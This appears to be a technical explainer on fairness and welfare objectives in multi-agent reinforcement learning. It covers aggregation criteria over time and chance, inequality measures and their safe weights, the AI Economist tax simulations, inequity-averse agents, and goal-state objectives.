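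The test is easier to pass for the Nash product. Let $\Delta_i$ be agent $i$'s true gain over the benchmark and $\tilde\Delta_i$ its gain according to the proxy. The proxy is consistent exactly when

$$\tilde\Delta_i = \lambda_i \Delta_i^{\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i > 0$ can differ between agents but $\alpha > 0$ must be the same for all. The $\lambda_i$ multiply every outcome's product by the same number, and raising all products to the same power keeps their order. This is why taking the square root of both orchard rewards changed the choice by sum but not the choice by product. If $\alpha$ were different for each agent, the proxy would give some agents more influence than others.

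Whether a proxy passes can depend on the benchmark. A household with solar panels uses its own power first to replace expensive grid electricity, then for less important needs, and exports the rest. The operator doesn't know what the household's own use is worth, so total generation is a poor proxy for the household's gain over having no solar power. Hall and colleagues therefore use zero exports as the benchmark. As long as the household exports something, its gain over this benchmark is proportional to the amount exported, which the operator can measure. The $\lambda_i$ account for any difference between households in the price or value of each exported kilowatt.

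Because the true costs are unknown, a designer has to base the test on an argument about how the proxy relates to them, like the one about exports. If there is no such argument, Hall and colleagues recommend assuming less comparability, changing the welfare function or its benchmark, or finding a better proxy.

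## How should welfare be counted over time and under chance?

A welfare function takes one number per agent, but each agent receives a reward at every step, and chance makes these rewards differ between runs of the same joint policy. To get a single score, a designer has to sum over time, average over chance and combine across agents, and has to choose the order of these three operations.

For the sum, any order gives the same result. If $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, then

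$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_{i,t}\right] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i r_{i,t}\right],$$

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Weighted sums behave in the same way, but non-linear welfare functions such as the minimum and the product do not. Suppose A gets 10 and B gets 0 on Monday, and the reverse happens on Tuesday. The daily minimums add up to 0, while the minimum of the two totals is 10.

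### Four criteria

Adding over time, averaging over chance and applying the welfare function can be done in six orders. Swapping the first two when they are adjacent never changes the result, so there are only four different criteria. Hall and colleagues define them for costs. In the version for rewards below, $W$ is the welfare function and $r_t$ is the list of all agents' rewards at step $t$.

| Criterion | Label | Formula | What the welfare function scores |
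|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-expected | SCE | $\sum_t W(\mathbb{E}[r_t])$ | Average rewards at each step |
| Stage-realised | SEC | $\sum_t \mathbb{E}[W(r_t)]$ | Actual rewards at each step |
| Run-expected | CES | $W(\mathbb{E}[\sum_t r_t])$ | Average totals over the whole run |
| Run-realised | ECS | $\mathbb{E}[W(\sum_t r_t)]$ | Actual totals over the whole run |

Unlike the two stage criteria, the two run criteria let a good day make up for a bad one. Economists call the expected criteria ex-ante, because they apply to prospects before chance events occur, and the realised criteria ex-post.

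### One task, assigned twice

Hall and colleagues compare the criteria on a small example in which a controller has to assign a task to two agents twice. If one agent does the task alone, it bears a cost of 10 and the other bears none. If they split it, each bears a cost of 8. The score is the largest cost, so lower is better.

Splitting the task both times scores 8 + 8 = 16 on every criterion, since the costs are equal and nothing is random. If the agents take turns, the largest cost at each stage is 10, so the stage criteria give 10 + 10 = 20. Over the whole run each agent bears a cost of 10, so the run criteria give 10.

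The controller can also toss a coin, either separately at each stage or once to decide who goes first. Each agent's expected cost per stage is then 5, so both policies score 10 on the stage-expected criterion. They differ on the run-realised criterion. With separate tosses, the same agent gets both tasks half the time and bears a cost of 20, so the largest total averages 15.

| Policy | Stage-expected | Stage-realised | Run-expected | Run-realised |
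|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 16 | **16** | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 20 | 20 | **10** | **10** |
| Toss a coin at each stage | **10** | 20 | **10** | 15 |
| Toss once for the order | **10** | 20 | **10** | **10** |

Only the stage-realised criterion favours splitting, even though splitting costs each agent 16 in total and taking turns costs each agent 10. Splitting can still be the right choice if nothing later makes up for a bad stage, such as a night without heating. Only the run-realised criterion penalises separate coin tosses for sometimes giving one agent both tasks but does not penalise taking turns. Adding up the agents' costs gives 32 for splitting and 20 for each of the other policies, whatever the order of the operations.

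### Thirteen buses and two zones

The same researchers tested the criteria in a simulation of public transport. An operator has 13 buses. Six normally serve a city and three serve a suburb, and the operator decides each day where to send the four spares. Demand in the suburb is constant, while demand in the city switches at random between moderate and high. After each day, a bus has a 2% chance of needing a day of maintenance if it ran in the city and a 1% chance if it ran in the suburb.

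A zone's reward is the total waiting time that its extra buses save. With $d_i$ travellers, $n_i$ normal buses, $u_i$ extra ones and a round trip of 60 minutes, this is

$$V_i = d_i\left(\frac{60}{2n_i} - \frac{60}{2(n_i+u_i)}\right).$$

One extra bus cuts the average wait from 10 to 7.5 minutes in the suburb and from 5 to about 4.3 minutes in the city.

The researchers simulated seven days 1,000 times. When the objective was the sum of the two zones' savings, all four criteria led to the same allocation, with more spares going to the city because of its higher demand. When the objective was the minimum, the gap between the zones narrowed, and the criteria led to different plans:

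- The stage-realised criterion equalised the savings every day. An extra bus saves more time in the city when demand there is high, so on those days the operator sent more buses to the suburb to keep the savings equal. Over the week, the other criteria Pareto-dominated this one.
- Under both expected criteria, the operator planned around the probabilities. The city got more buses on high-demand days, and the suburb got its compensation on moderate days. This almost equalised the savings in a typical week, when about a quarter of the days had high demand. In a week with high demand every day, a large gap remained.
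- Under the run-realised criterion, the operator kept track of past savings and compensated whichever zone was behind. The gap at the end of the week was much smaller in both kinds of week.

The operator knew the demand probabilities exactly. A learning system would have to estimate them, which adds risk to plans that rely on moderate demand on later days.

### Fair on average or fair every time?

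The same choice arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a policy earns several rewards at once, which may stand for goals, such as low cost and speed, or for different people. Researchers call the run-expected criterion "scalarised expected returns" and the run-realised one "expected scalarised returns". Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, recommend the first if a policy will run many times and its average result matters, and the second if the result of a single run matters. For example, a commuter with a monthly budget who has to be on time on 75% of days can judge the month as a whole, while one who must never be late has to judge every trip.

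In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) give an example where the two criteria rank a pair of policies differently. The first policy tosses a coin to decide which of two users gets a reward of 1, and the other user gets 0. The second policy always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. The welfare function is the geometric mean, which for two users is the square root of the product of their rewards. Under the first policy, each user's expected reward is 0.5, so the expected rewards score 0.5, but every actual run scores 0. The second policy scores just under 0.5 in every run. The first policy therefore ranks higher under the run-expected criterion, and the second ranks higher under the run-realised criterion.

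The gap always goes in the same direction. For a concave welfare function, such as the minimum or the geometric mean, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W(R)] \le W(\mathbb{E}[R]),$$

where $R$ is the list of the agents' returns. The run-expected score can therefore make a policy look fairer than any of its runs.

Most papers nevertheless apply the welfare function to expected returns. Recent examples include *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026). In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and state that, because the welfare function is non-linear, only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment. Non-linearity explains why the welfare of expected returns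 differs from expected welfare, but it doesn't show which of them is fair.

Both criteria have drawbacks. In the example from Fan and colleagues, the run-realised criterion rejects the coin toss even though it gives both users a higher expected reward. It also gives the same score to tossing a coin for an indivisible prize and always giving the prize to A, since someone ends up with nothing either way. The run-expected criterion can rank a lottery above all of its possible results. Harsanyi's theorem implies that only a weighted sum avoids both this problem and the conflict with the agents' expected rewards, because it alone respects those rewards and also treats the group's score as an expected utility.

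### Why the policy may need a memory

The criteria also differ in the information a policy needs. Hall and colleagues point out that three of them depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state at each stage. A randomised policy based only on the current state and stage number can produce any achievable set of these frequencies. The run-realised criterion also depends on which rewards occur together in the same run, so the policy may need a record of the rewards each agent has already received.

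Fan and colleagues illustrate this with $n$ users. One user, chosen at random, first gets a reward of 1. The controller then reaches the same state whichever user that was, and gives 1 to every user except one of its choice. If it remembers the lucky user and leaves that user out, everyone ends up with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right user with probability $1/n$. Otherwise someone ends up with 0, which makes the geometric mean 0. Its expected welfare is therefore $1/n$, or 0.1 with ten users. This failure does not show up under the run-expected criterion, because leaving out a user at random still gives each user an expected reward of $1/n + (n-1)/n = 1$, a perfect score.

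The controller can track a running total for each agent instead of the whole history. Hall and colleagues add these totals to the state, after which standard methods apply. Fan and colleagues' learning algorithm estimates each user's future rewards, adds them to what the user has already received, and picks the action with the highest welfare. They tested it on a simulated taxi that serves several routes and carries one passenger at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm had the highest geometric mean of the methods they compared. The best fixed weighting of the routes earned the highest total reward but the lowest geometric mean, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. Using the same learned estimates without the running totals lowered both the total reward and the geometric mean.

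*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) also reports fairer results when policies can use a record of past rewards. Its welfare function is a sum that gives more weight to worse-off users.

The problem remains hard even when policies can use memory. Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy with the highest expected geometric mean is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best result in every case unless P = NP. Their proof turns a known hard problem, dividing indivisible goods among people, into a problem for a learning agent. Each step presents one item, and each action gives it to one user, so a nearly optimal policy would yield a nearly optimal division. The problem is hard even when nothing is random. The run-expected criterion does have an efficient method. Randomising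 helps there because giving A an item with probability 0.3 counts the same as giving A 30% of it.

### How much of the past should count?

A designer can also check fairness several times during a run. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country throughout. Each country ends up with 40,000 under either plan, so the whole-run criteria treat the plans as equal, although B waits two months under the first.

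Periodic checks can distinguish the two plans. If each month's score is the smaller of the two running totals, the first plan scores 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 over the four months and the second scores 100,000. Alamdari and colleagues also allow checks at every step, or after a particular event such as every millionth delivery.

Running totals become a burden in long runs. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, show that the number of possible totals per agent grows with the length of the run, and that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five agents, rewards between 0 and 1 and totals sorted into bins of width 1, there are $100^5$, or ten billion, combinations after 100 steps. They propose a memory that fades:

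$$Z_{i,t} = \gamma_p Z_{i,t-1} + r_{i,t}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma_p < 1.$$

The remembered total $Z_{i,t}$ then never exceeds the largest possible reward divided by $1-\gamma_p$. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the same five agents need $10^5$ combinations, however long the run lasts.

Fading memory also changes who gets what. Suppose Alice receives one unit at each of ten steps before Bob joins. With a perfect memory, a controller that protects the worst-off gives Bob the next ten units. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, Bob's remembered total overtakes Alice's after five. Kumar and Yeoh think fully compensating Bob could be unfair to Alice, since he was absent when she received her units. That argument is weaker if Bob was there all along and the system gave him nothing, so a designer shouldn't set $\gamma_p$ on computational grounds alone.

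Compensation can also fail if the controller keeps replanning. Hall and colleagues simulated an energy manager that protects the worst-off household over a planning period. One of its plans gave a household no grid energy in the first steps and made up for it later. Such controllers make a new plan after each step, so the household might never get the later energy.

### Parties with different discount rates

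Even the sum requires care if the parties value the future differently. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describe a hotel that earns its owners, Alice and Bob, $3 million each per year. They can expand it once. In that year each of them loses $1 million instead of earning $3 million, and from then on each earns $6 million a year. Alice values each year two-thirds as much as the year before, and Bob values it one-third as much. Their formula gives these discounted totals, in millions of dollars:

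| Expand after | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Expanding at once gives Alice 2 more than never expanding, and Bob 2.5 less. A delay of $k$ years multiplies her gain by $(2/3)^k$ and his loss by $(1/3)^k$, so his loss shrinks faster. The net gain, $2(2/3)^k - 2.5(1/3)^k$, is highest at $k = 2$.

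Nothing about the hotel changes during those two years, so the best policy has to count them. A policy without a counter can randomise instead, and expanding with probability 1/4 each year yields 13.67. Bahmani and colleagues prove that some step-counting policy always maximises the sum, and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. In the long run, this policy does what is best for the most patient party. Finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard.

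The best policy also depends on counting time from the original year zero. A planner who repeated the calculation every year, with the current year as year zero, would always decide to wait two more years, so the hotel would never expand and the sum would be 13.5.

All this assumes that the discount factors reflect what the parties want. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor is often used only to keep totals finite and help the algorithm converge. If two agents' factors differ only because of this, the designer has no reason to give the more patient agent more say over the distant future.

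## Should reducing inequality be part of the target?

In the orchard, the plan with the highest sum leaves A with 10 points and B, who cleans the river nearly all day, with 1. A designer who finds this unacceptable can add a term for inequality to the global objective. An uneven division may be bad in itself, or it may have bad effects. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that people accept an allocation rule more readily if they see it as fair. If such effects already lower the agents' rewards, a separate term for inequality would count them twice.

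The measures in this section compare both the levels of the agents' rewards and the differences between them, so they need full comparability.

### What inequality measures leave out

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the agents' rewards or losses, $\bar x$ their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The table shows four common measures and their values for two outcomes from Hall and colleagues, one with losses of 1 and 2 and the other with losses of 3 and 3.

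| Measure | Formula | Costs 1 and 2 | Costs 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | $\sum_{i,j} \lvert x_i - x_j \rvert \,/\, (2n \sum_i x_i)$ | 1/6 | 0 |
| Mean absolute deviation | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert x_i - \bar x \rvert$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | $\sigma / \bar x$ | 1/3 | 0 |
| Jain index | $(\sum_i x_i)^2 \,/\, (n \sum_i x_i^2)$ | 0.9 | 1 |

Lower values mean more equality for the first three measures but less for the Jain index, which equals $k/n$ if $k$ of $n$ agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing.

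Used alone, all four measures rank costs of 3 and 3 above costs of 1 and 2, although both agents are worse off. Each measure takes its best value whenever the agents' costs are equal, however high those costs are, so it ranks any equal outcome above any unequal one.

The measures can also respond differently to the same change in costs. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the mean absolute deviation at 1/2 but cuts the Gini index from 1/6 to 1/46. Doubling both costs doubles the mean absolute deviation but doesn't change the Gini index. The mean absolute deviation can also violate the Pigou–Dalton principle, which economists usually want a measure to satisfy. Under this principle, a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one counts as an improvement if it is smaller than the gap between them. Suppose four agents have rewards of 1, 3, 8 and 8, and the second gives 1 to the first. The Gini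 index falls from 0.325 to 0.3, but the mean absolute deviation stays at 3 because both agents remain below the mean.

### How much weight can inequality have?

The obvious repair is to combine inequality with the total. For losses, a designer might minimise

$$L = \sum_i x_i + w \sum_i \lvert x_i - \bar x \rvert,$$

where the weight $w$ expresses how much inequality matters. This works only if $w$ is small enough.

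Suppose four drivers have travel times of 60, 80, 80 and 80 minutes. The total is 300 and the mean is 75, so the absolute deviations add up to 15 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 30. With $w = 1$, the score is 330. If the times rise to 64, 80.1, 80.1 and 80.1, every driver is slower and the total is 304.3. But the deviations add up to only 24.15, so the score improves to 328.45. Training a system on this score would reward it for delaying all four drivers in this way.

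To find the largest safe weight, note that deviations above and below the mean always balance. The sum of absolute deviations is therefore twice the sum over the agents above the mean:

$$\sum_i \lvert x_i - \bar x \rvert = 2 \sum_{x_i > \bar x} (x_i - \bar x).$$

Let $p$ agents have losses above the mean, and raise the loss of one agent below it by a small amount $\delta$. The mean rises by $\delta/n$, so each of the $p$ terms on the right shrinks by $\delta/n$, and the sum of deviations falls by $2p\delta/n$. The total loss meanwhile rises by $\delta$. The score changes by

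$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{2wp}{n}\right).$$

For the score never to improve when an agent is made worse off, this must not be negative, even in the worst case, where one agent is below the mean and all $n-1$ others are above it. That gives

$$w \le \frac{n}{2(n-1)}.$$

Raising a loss that is already above the mean never reduces the deviations, so this case adds no further condition. The limit on $w$ is 1 for two agents, 2/3 for four and 5/9 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the group grows. A designer who doesn't know how many agents there will be can keep $w$ below 1/2. With $w = 2/3$, the two sets of travel times score 320 and 320.4, which is the right order. But exactly at the limit, an extra minute for the only driver below the mean can leave the score unchanged.

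The same limit applies when the designer maximises total reward minus $w$ times the sum of the deviations. If the formula uses the average deviation instead of the sum, the limit on $w$ is $n$ times as large, so a weight copied from a formula that uses the average into one that uses the sum can exceed the limit without anyone noticing.

A fixed cap on inequality has the same defect as giving inequality too large a weight. If a designer allows only outcomes with a Gini index below 0.1, the cap rules out costs of 1 and 2 but permits costs of 3 and 3, which are worse for both agents.

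### Weighting agents by rank

The generalised Gini function avoids the problem by construction. In the version Siddique and colleagues use, the designer sorts the rewards from lowest to highest, $R_{(1)} \le \dots \le R_{(n)}$, and maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \omega_k R_{(k)}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_n > 0, \qquad \sum_k \omega_k = 1.$$

A higher reward for any agent raises the score because every weight is positive. Lower rewards get larger weights, so a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one also raises it. Because the rewards are sorted, the score doesn't depend on which agent receives which reward. Equal weights would give the average, and putting all the weight on $R_{(1)}$ would give the minimum.

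With two agents, this is the same as the earlier mixture of the average and the minimum, with $\omega_1 = (1+\gamma)/2$. So in the orchard, putting more weight on the worse-off agent changes the choice from P1 to P2 and then to P3, as before.

Some composites are equivalent to weighting costs by rank. Hall and colleagues mention the average cost multiplied by $1 + \gamma G$, where $G$ is the Gini index and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The Gini index here only adjusts each cost's weight according to its rank, and every weight stays positive. With $\gamma = 1$, the two sets of travel times score 78.75 and 79.09, so the slower set correctly ranks as worse.

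Multiplying equality by productivity is another popular composite. It looks like a different idea, but it comes close to the edge of what the Pareto condition allows. Let $C_i$ be agent $i$'s coins, and define equality as $1 - \frac{n}{n-1}G$, which is 0 when one agent has everything and 1 when all have the same. Multiplying this by the total number of coins gives

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{n-1}G\right)\sum_i C_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{2(n-k)}{n-1}\, C_{(k)}.$$

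With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so an extra coin for the richest agent does not change the score. With two agents, the score is twice the minimum, which is not obvious from the name "equality times productivity". If the designer leaves out the factor $n/(n-1)$ and uses equality as Perolat and colleagues define it, the richest agent keeps a small positive weight. In the orchard, P2 and P3 then tie at 8.

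### The AI Economist

The best-known system trained on such scores is the AI Economist, developed at the software company Salesforce between 2020 and 2022. Zheng, Trott and colleagues presented the first results in *The AI Economist* (2020) and a fuller comparison in a 2021 paper with the same title but a new subtitle.

In the 2021 study, four or ten agents gather wood and stone on a grid, trade them for coins and build houses. Agents differ in skill, so one may earn 10 coins for a house and another 30. Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with its coins at a diminishing rate and falls with its labour. A planner, also a learning system, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can't see skills, and agents can change how much they work in response to the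 taxes. To keep the two levels of learning stable, the researchers trained the agents first without taxes, then with highly random rates, before the planner began to optimise.

The planner's objective was either equality times productivity, in the form above, or a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with weights proportional to $1/C_i$ and scaled to add up to 1. The researchers call the weighted sum utilitarian, although its weights favour the poor. Labour lowers the weighted sum because it lowers utility, while the product includes only the agents' coins.

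The weighted sum can also fall when every agent becomes better off, because the weights depend on the outcome and a rich agent's weight shrinks as it gets richer. Suppose two agents do the same amount of work and have 10 and 100 coins. With the utility function from the study, and leaving out the common cost of labour, the score is about 9.75. If they have 10.1 and 400 coins instead, the score falls to about 9.44, even though both have more. Fixed weights, or weights that depend only on rank, do not have this problem.

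The researchers compared the learned taxes with no taxes, a simplified version of the US federal schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that is optimal in a simple one-step economy. In such an economy the planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula. In the larger simulation it did better:

| Gain over the Saez tax | Weighted sum of utilities | Equality times productivity |
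|---|---|---|
| Four agents | over 8% | over 12% |
| Ten agents | 2% | 8.6% |

The Saez formula needs an estimate of how strongly income responds to taxes, and the researchers made the comparison fairly demanding by using whichever value gave the formula its best score. For the four agents this was about 3, while a standard regression on the simulated data gave 0.87. The percentages in the two columns can't be compared with each other because the utility function, unlike a count of coins, has an arbitrary zero, and moving it would change the 8%.

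More importantly, which of two existing tax systems is better for this small economy depends on the objective. The Saez tax always beat the US schedule on the weighted sum, but the US schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The learned taxes were similar under both objectives with four agents, but with ten they differed, and the overall rates were lower under equality times productivity.

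The 2020 study reported that, with simulated agents, its learned tax gave a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the Saez tax. In an experiment with people recruited online, who earned real money, the learned tax only matched the Saez tax on that trade-off, though it scored higher on welfare weighted by inverse income.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the published result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on the welfare function and because real taxpayers can respond in ways the simulation leaves out. Later projects have mostly increased the scale. Rawat reports that in 2024 Mi and colleagues built a simulated economy with up to ten thousand households, and multi-agent learning again beat older methods on welfare. The households learned to avoid taxes, as Zheng and colleagues' agents had. A 2025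 system from Mi and colleagues raised output per person to about four times the level under the Saez tax, but that measure doesn't include equality. These studies support training a planner and taxpayers together, but they don't settle which welfare function the planner should have.

### Agents that dislike inequality

So far inequality has been part of the score for the group. A designer can instead build it into each agent's reward, which changes what the agents try to do. The model comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who used it to explain why people in experiments give up money to avoid unequal results. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* adapted it to learning agents in 2018. Agent $i$ trains on

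$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_i - e_j, 0),$$

where $r_i$ is its ordinary reward and $e_i$ is a running total of its rewards that fades over time. The fading total is necessary because two agents rarely pick apples at exactly the same step. The parameter $\alpha$ penalises an agent for being behind the others, and $\beta$ penalises it for being ahead.

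Which aversion helped more depended on the game. In Cleanup, it was the aversion to being ahead. In groups of five agents with this aversion, two consistently cleaned the river, since cleaning is a quick way to let others catch up, and the group's total reward was high. The aversion to being behind had no such effect in Cleanup, but it was the more useful of the two in Harvest, where the danger is picking apples too fast for them to grow back. Agents that were behind fined those that took too much, and one agent with this aversion among five was enough to keep the orchard productive. Each fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, so the group lost a large part of its gains to fines.

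When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra penalties, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that the penalties work partly as an early warning, because overharvesting opens a gap between agents at once but does its damage much later. If so, inequity aversion helped by solving a learning problem, and the results are weak evidence that equality itself was a good objective. In Cleanup, selfish agents could also exploit those averse to being ahead, so most of the group had to share that aversion for the method to work.

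It would be a mistake to add up these modified rewards and use the result as the global objective. If all agents have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the running totals are replaced by the rewards themselves, the sum is

$$\sum_i u_i = \sum_i r_i - \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n-1}\sum_{i<j} \lvert r_i - r_j \rvert.$$

One more point for the best-off agent changes the formula's value by $1 - (\alpha + \beta)$. When $\alpha + \beta = 1$, the formula is identical to equality times productivity. When $\alpha + \beta$ is above 1, the formula can rank an outcome higher even though everyone is worse off. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which add up to far more than 1. Such values can be useful for training even if they are indefensible as a statement of what the designer wants.

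### Agents with unequal roles

The agents in the 2018 experiments had identical abilities and earned the same for each apple, so a gap in rewards was a reasonable sign that someone was taking too much. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Harvest in which five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. The first group earned less even when everyone behaved well. Inequity aversion penalised them so heavily that they stopped moving, and the other five collected the apples.

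A related method penalised an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the average of the others' departed from a target, here equality. Agents with lower rewards learned to aim their beams at those with higher rewards, removing them from play and narrowing the gap.

Demir and colleagues propose to compare each agent's running total with its own range so far:

$$\tilde e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}.$$

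They also give agents with more influence on the environment a stronger social term, and replace full knowledge of everyone's rewards with estimates that agents pass on when they meet. With these changes, both groups harvested actively and shot at one another less, and the agents with lower rewards no longer singled out the others.

Rescaling involves a judgment about fairness, because the threefold difference in reward no longer counts as inequality. That is sensible if the difference reflects, say, the size of two delivery vans, but much less so if it is the injustice the designer wanted to correct. The range used for rescaling also comes from what the agent has experienced, so an agent that has only ever received small rewards is judged against those. Rescaling can help agents learn to cooperate, but a designer who also wants to know whether the division is fair still has to look at the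 unscaled rewards.

### Who is on the losing side?

A single number for inequality does not identify which agents lose. The Gini index is the same whichever agent receives the least, even if the designer computes it on totals over the whole run so that taking turns counts as equal.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues object to this anonymity in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026). In one of their tests, four agents compete for a single server. The table gives some of the averages over 100 runs. A lower coefficient of variation means less inequality.

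| Method | Server use | Lowest agent's share | Highest agent's share | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| WQMIX, a general method for teams | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| SOTO, trained on a generalised Gini function | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| FEN, a fairness method, with the new constraint | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The methods that rank best in the last column leave the server idle most of the time, so the pure inequality measure fails in trained systems too.

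In the third row, the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that scores well on its own objective, the generalised Gini function. One agent took nearly all the server time and another got none. Sharing the same server use equally would score about 0.25. Giving 0.98 to one agent scores less, because the best-off agent's weight must be below 1/4. Replacing the objective would therefore be the wrong response, although a constraint might still help the algorithm learn.

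The alternative that Nguyen and colleagues propose starts from a band around the mean. An agent within the band counts as equal enough, and an agent outside it has an excess equal to its distance from the edge:

$$\epsilon_i = \max\left(\lvert x_i - \bar x \rvert - \tau \bar x,\; 0\right), \qquad H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert \epsilon_i - \bar\epsilon \rvert.$$

Each agent's excess shows whether it is outside the band, and $H$ measures how unevenly the excess is spread across agents. The training method limits the average of $H$ and penalises each agent for its own excess. Adding the method to existing algorithms usually raised the lowest share a little or left it near zero.

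The excesses are useful for diagnosis, but $H$ is a poor target. If two agents get 0 and two get 2, all four are equally far from the mean, so their excesses are equal and $H = 0$, a perfect score, even though the Gini index is 0.5. With no tolerance band, moving half a unit from a rich agent to a poor one raises $H$ to 0.5, although the paper states that equalising transfers never increase it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating agents above and below the mean separately when direction matters, which it does in nearly any allocation problem.

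### Levelling down

Choosing costs of 3 and 3 over costs of 1 and 2 is open to what Derek Parfit, in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, called the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be good in at least one way, even when this only takes things from the better-off and helps nobody. Parfit's example is blinding the sighted in a world where some people are blind. Many people find it absurd that this could be an improvement in any respect.

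Learning agents level down when their rewards encourage it. In one of Hughes and colleagues' small games, two players sit in separate rooms, and one has twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player can press a button that destroys the richer player's remaining apples and benefits no one. Selfish agents did not press it, but agents averse to having less than others did.

Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. Larry Temkin accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect, equality, but denies that it would be better overall, because welfare matters too. He also questions the principle behind the objection, that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Many people think it is bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even when making the wicked less happy would help no one. If that view is reasonable, an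 outcome can be bad in a way that is not bad for anyone, and inequality may be bad in this way too.

Parfit's own alternative was prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and that gaps between people do not matter in themselves. A prioritarian maximises $\sum_i f(R_i)$, where $f$ rises ever more slowly, as the square root does. On this view, taking from the better-off without helping anyone is not better in any respect. In the orchard, P2 has the highest sum of square roots.

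If the complete score respects the Pareto condition, as the generalised Gini function does, levelling down never wins, so a designer doesn't have to decide whether it is good in one respect. The egalitarian and prioritarian views still lead to different scores, which can favour different options. Suppose a decision gives A and B either 1 and 13 or 5 and 6, and does not affect a third agent, C. With rank weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, from worst off to best off, the more equal option wins if C has 0, and the less equal one wins if C has 20. C's position changes the ranks of A and B, and so the relative weight of their gains and losses. The sum of square roots favours 5 and 6 in both cases. An egalitarian can accept the dependence on C, since inequality is a relation between everyone in the group, but a prioritarian considers it a mistake because the decision doesn't affect C.

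The prioritarian score has its own drawback, because it requires a meaningful zero. Adding 10 points to both agents' rewards under every orchard plan leaves all the gaps unchanged, and any set of rank weights still selects the same plan as before. The sum of square roots switches from P2 to P1, because with 11 points or more B no longer counts as badly off. A designer who uses such a function has to say what a reward of zero means, and for a learning agent the programmer has often set the zero arbitrarily.

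## When should the target be a state of the world?

Welfare functions and inequality measures need a meaningful reward for every agent, and some tasks don't have one. Suppose four programs each control one leg of a walking robot, and the designer wants the robot to reach a certain spot. The legs have no interests of their own, so fairness among them doesn't matter. It is simpler to describe the goal state and score the group by whether it gets there. This score depends on what the agents jointly observe and doesn't use their individual rewards.

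### How a goal becomes a score

Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, give a formal version. Let $o_t$ be the joint observation at step $t$. A goal map $m$ turns it into an achieved goal, $g_t = m(o_t)$, and the designer picks a commanded goal $g^*$. The group earns 1 at every step where the two match and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the agents maximise

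$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(g_t = g^*),$$

which is the discounted share of time that the joint policy $\pi$ spends in the goal. In a continuous space the chance of hitting one exact point is zero, so the researchers replace the match with the likelihood of reaching the goal at the next step.

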